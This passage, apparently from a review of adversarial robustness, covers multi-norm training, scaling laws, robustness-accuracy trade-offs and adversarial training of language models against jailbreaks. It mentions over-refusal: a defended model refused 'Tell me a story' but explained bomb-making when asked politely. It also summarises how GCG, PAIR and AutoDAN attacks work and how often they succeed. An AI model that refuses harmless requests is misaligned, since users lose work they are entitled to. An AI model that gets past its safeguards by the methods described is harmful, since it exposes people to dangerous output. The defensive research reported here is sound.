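Both losses are exactly linear, but an ℓ1 attacker can increase the second 32 times as much as the first. Lunk and colleagues found that ℓ∞ training makes gradients sparser, which may partly explain why ℓ1 attacks do so well against these models.

Training against attacks in several norms at once helps, but robustness to all of them remains low. *Robust CurveMoE* (2026) combines several expert networks and chooses among them for each input. Its union accuracy, the share of images classified correctly under all of ℓ1, ℓ2 and ℓ∞ attacks, was 18.2% on CIFAR-100, compared with 15.9% and 15.2% for two earlier methods. On ImageNet-100 it was 39.7%, compared with 37.5% and 35.8%. Architecture can also help. Singh, Croce and Hein found that ImageNet models trained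 against ℓ∞ attacks resisted unseen ℓ1 and ℓ2 attacks better when convolutions replaced the usual first layer, which cuts an image into patches.

### More data and larger networks

Mądry and colleagues' wide network did far better on its adversarial training images than on test images, so a shortage of data was a likely obstacle from the start. Image generators have since supplied synthetic training images in enormous numbers. RobustBench lists several results for one architecture, WideResNet-70-16, on CIFAR-10 at 8/255:

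| Extra training images | Year | Natural images | Robust |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 2020 | 85.3% | 57.1% |
| 1 million synthetic | 2021 | 88.5% | 64.2% |
| 100 million synthetic | 2021 | 88.7% | 66.1% |
| 50 million synthetic, better generator | 2023 | 93.3% | 70.7% |

The training recipes also changed between rows, so the data do not account for all of the improvement. Larger networks also did better. With the same 100 million synthetic images, a ResNet-18 reached 58.5%, a WideResNet-28-10 reached 63.4% and a WideResNet-70-16 reached 66.1%. Even the ResNet-18 was 14 points more robust than the wide network from 2017, which has 44.0% on the same leaderboard.

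The current CIFAR-10 record of 73.7% comes from *Adversarial Robustness Limits via Scaling-Law and Human-Alignment Studies*. Its researchers trained networks with between 6 and 316 million weights on 5 to 100 million synthetic images, and fitted formulas that predict the loss. One of these is

L = A/Nᵅ + B/Dᵝ + E,

where N is the number of weights, D is the number of images, and E is the loss that would remain if both were unlimited. The values of B and E depend on the quality of the synthetic images. For good images, the formula recommends increasing N and D at nearly the same rate as computation grows. Earlier researchers had used networks that were too large for their datasets. With the computation of the previous record, a network with less than a third as many weights did about one point better.

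The formula also predicts a ceiling of about 90% robust accuracy, even with perfect synthetic data. Reaching it would take about 10³⁰ arithmetic operations, roughly a billion times as many as the record network needed. Such a long extrapolation from one family of networks is uncertain, but the researchers found a possible reason for the ceiling. Three members of the team labelled the 2,629 attacked test images that the record network misclassified, and got about 64% right on average. If people classified all the other test images correctly, their overall accuracy would be 90.5%.

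Using GPT-4's answers, the researchers judged 727 of those images invalid because the attack had hidden the original object or produced what looked like a different one. Removing these images raises the network's robust accuracy to 79.5% and the human estimate to 96.5%. The human figure overstates human robustness, since the attack targeted the network and not people. Still, if an attack within the budget can change what an image shows, a correct decision boundary has to pass through the range of changes the budget allows, and flattening the boundary cannot make the original label right.

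The scaling study tracked loss and accuracy, so it does not show whether larger networks gained robustness through flatter decision boundaries. Paiton and colleagues compared two network sizes and found similar boundary curvatures, but they tested too few images to settle the question.

Gradient masking can also inflate leaderboard scores. MeanSparse, which adds a step to a trained network to make its internal features sparser, appeared to raise the CIFAR-10 record network's accuracy under AutoAttack to 75.3%. An attack using a smooth approximation of the added step cut this to 73.1%, below the original network's accuracy. On CIFAR-100, the same check reduced another MeanSparse model's accuracy from 44.8% to 42.3%, again slightly below that of the network it was built on. *VanillaBench* (Bunzel, 2026) lists a MeanSparse model first on ImageNet, with 62.1% under AutoAttack at 4/255, but this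 figure may be too high for the same reason.

### The cost in ordinary accuracy

Bunzel compared 186 robust models with ordinary networks, using RobustBench entries dating up to 2024. The next table compares leading robust models with the best ordinary network on each dataset. The CIFAR-100 model ranks first on RobustBench.

| Dataset and budget | Robust accuracy | Natural accuracy | Best ordinary network | Difference |
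|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10, 8/255 | 73.7% | 93.7% | 99.5% | 5.8 points |
| CIFAR-100, 8/255 | 42.7% | 75.2% | 96.1% | 20.9 points |
| ImageNet, 4/255 | 62.1% | 78.8% | 91.0% | 12.2 points |

These differences overstate how much adversarial training reduces performance, because the best ordinary networks use different architectures and some were trained on huge additional datasets. Where Bunzel could match the architecture exactly, the average drop under ℓ∞ was 7.9 points on CIFAR-10, 14.0 on CIFAR-100 and 8.5 on ImageNet. However, about a quarter of the robust CIFAR models had extra training data, which probably hides part of the drop.

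Tsipras and colleagues argued in 2019 that some loss of accuracy is unavoidable. An example based on their argument has two labels, +1 and −1, and one strong feature that equals the label 95% of the time. Each of 3,072 weak features equals 0.06 times the label plus zero-mean random noise with a standard deviation of 1. Averaging the weak features identifies the label more than 99.9% of the time. But an attacker who can move every feature by 0.06 can cancel the weak features' connection with the label. No classifier can then be right more than 95% of the time, and one that relies only on the weak features does no better than chance.

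Morris and colleagues recount a reply by Nakkiran, who constructed a problem in which every linear classifier satisfies

robust error + (natural error)^γ ≥ 1

for some positive exponent γ (unrelated to the local linearity error). As the natural error approaches zero, the robust error approaches 100%. This is the kind of conflict that Nakkiran and Morris and colleagues attribute to classifiers that are too simple.

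More flexible classifiers would not remove the conflict between natural and robust accuracy in the example with weak features, because the attack destroys information that no classifier can recover. The WideResNet-70-16 results suggest that natural images only partly resemble that example, since better data raised both accuracies. Combining networks can also reduce the conflict. MixedNUTS, which mixes the outputs of an ordinary and a robust network, has 95.2% natural and 69.7% robust accuracy on CIFAR-10.

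### Language models

A language model reads text as tokens, which are words or parts of words, so an attacker cannot change its input by a tiny amount, as they could with a pixel. But the model first turns each token into a list of numbers, called an embedding, that can vary continuously. *Efficient Adversarial Training in LLMs with Continuous Attacks* (Xhonneux, Günnemann and colleagues, 2024) applies adversarial training to these embeddings.

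For a harmful request x, they choose a refusal y and a harmful reply ŷ. Ten gradient steps move each token's embedding by up to 5–10% of the average embedding length, in whatever way makes the harmful reply most likely. Training then reduces

−log f(y | x + δ) + log f(ŷ | x + δ),

where f is the probability that the model gives to a reply. This makes the refusal more likely and the harmful reply less likely despite the perturbation. A model could satisfy this objective by refusing everything, so one version of the method, CAT, also trains on ordinary conversations. Another version, CAPO, discourages large departures from the original model instead.

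Finding an embedding perturbation takes 20 forward and backward passes, compared with 2,570 for R2D2, an earlier method that trains on adversarial text. The saving would matter little if the training protected only against changes to embeddings, because real attackers have to use text. GCG, one of the test attacks, appends a string of tokens to the request rather than slightly changing the existing embeddings, so a bound on the loss for perturbations of the size allowed in training does not cover it.

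Much of the protection still transferred. Xhonneux and colleagues trained five models with 2 to 7 billion weights and tested them on 40 harmful requests. PAIR, an attack in which another language model repeatedly rewrites the request, succeeded 10% of the time against Zephyr-7B trained with CAT and 40% of the time against the R2D2 version. Phi-3-mini trained with CAPO resisted GCG, PAIR and AutoDAN on every request. With CAT, however, PAIR still often succeeded against Phi-3-mini and Mistral-7B. Fine-tuning Gemma without perturbations did not make it more robust, so the perturbations were essential.

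The researchers also report a correlation of 0.99 between the loss under embedding attacks and the loss under GCG. The p-value of 0.0075 implies that they calculated it from only about four models.

As with images, robustness involves a trade-off, and larger budgets made Gemma more robust but less useful. Models could also learn the style of harmful requests instead of their content. The R2D2 model refused "Tell me a story" but would explain how to build a bomb if asked politely. Xhonneux and colleagues noticed the same sensitivity to phrasing in their own models, although these refused far fewer harmless requests.

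CAPO gave about as much robustness with one gradient step as with ten. This hints at local linearity, because in image classifiers one-step training works only while the loss stays close to linear. Xhonneux and colleagues evaluated their models by attack success, loss and usefulness, but did not measure curvature. Existing methods should be enough to measure it. The difference log f(y | x + δ) − log f(ŷ | x + δ) is zero where the model assigns the refusal and the harmful reply equal probability. These points form a decision boundary in embedding space, and finite differences could estimate how sharply it bends before and after training.
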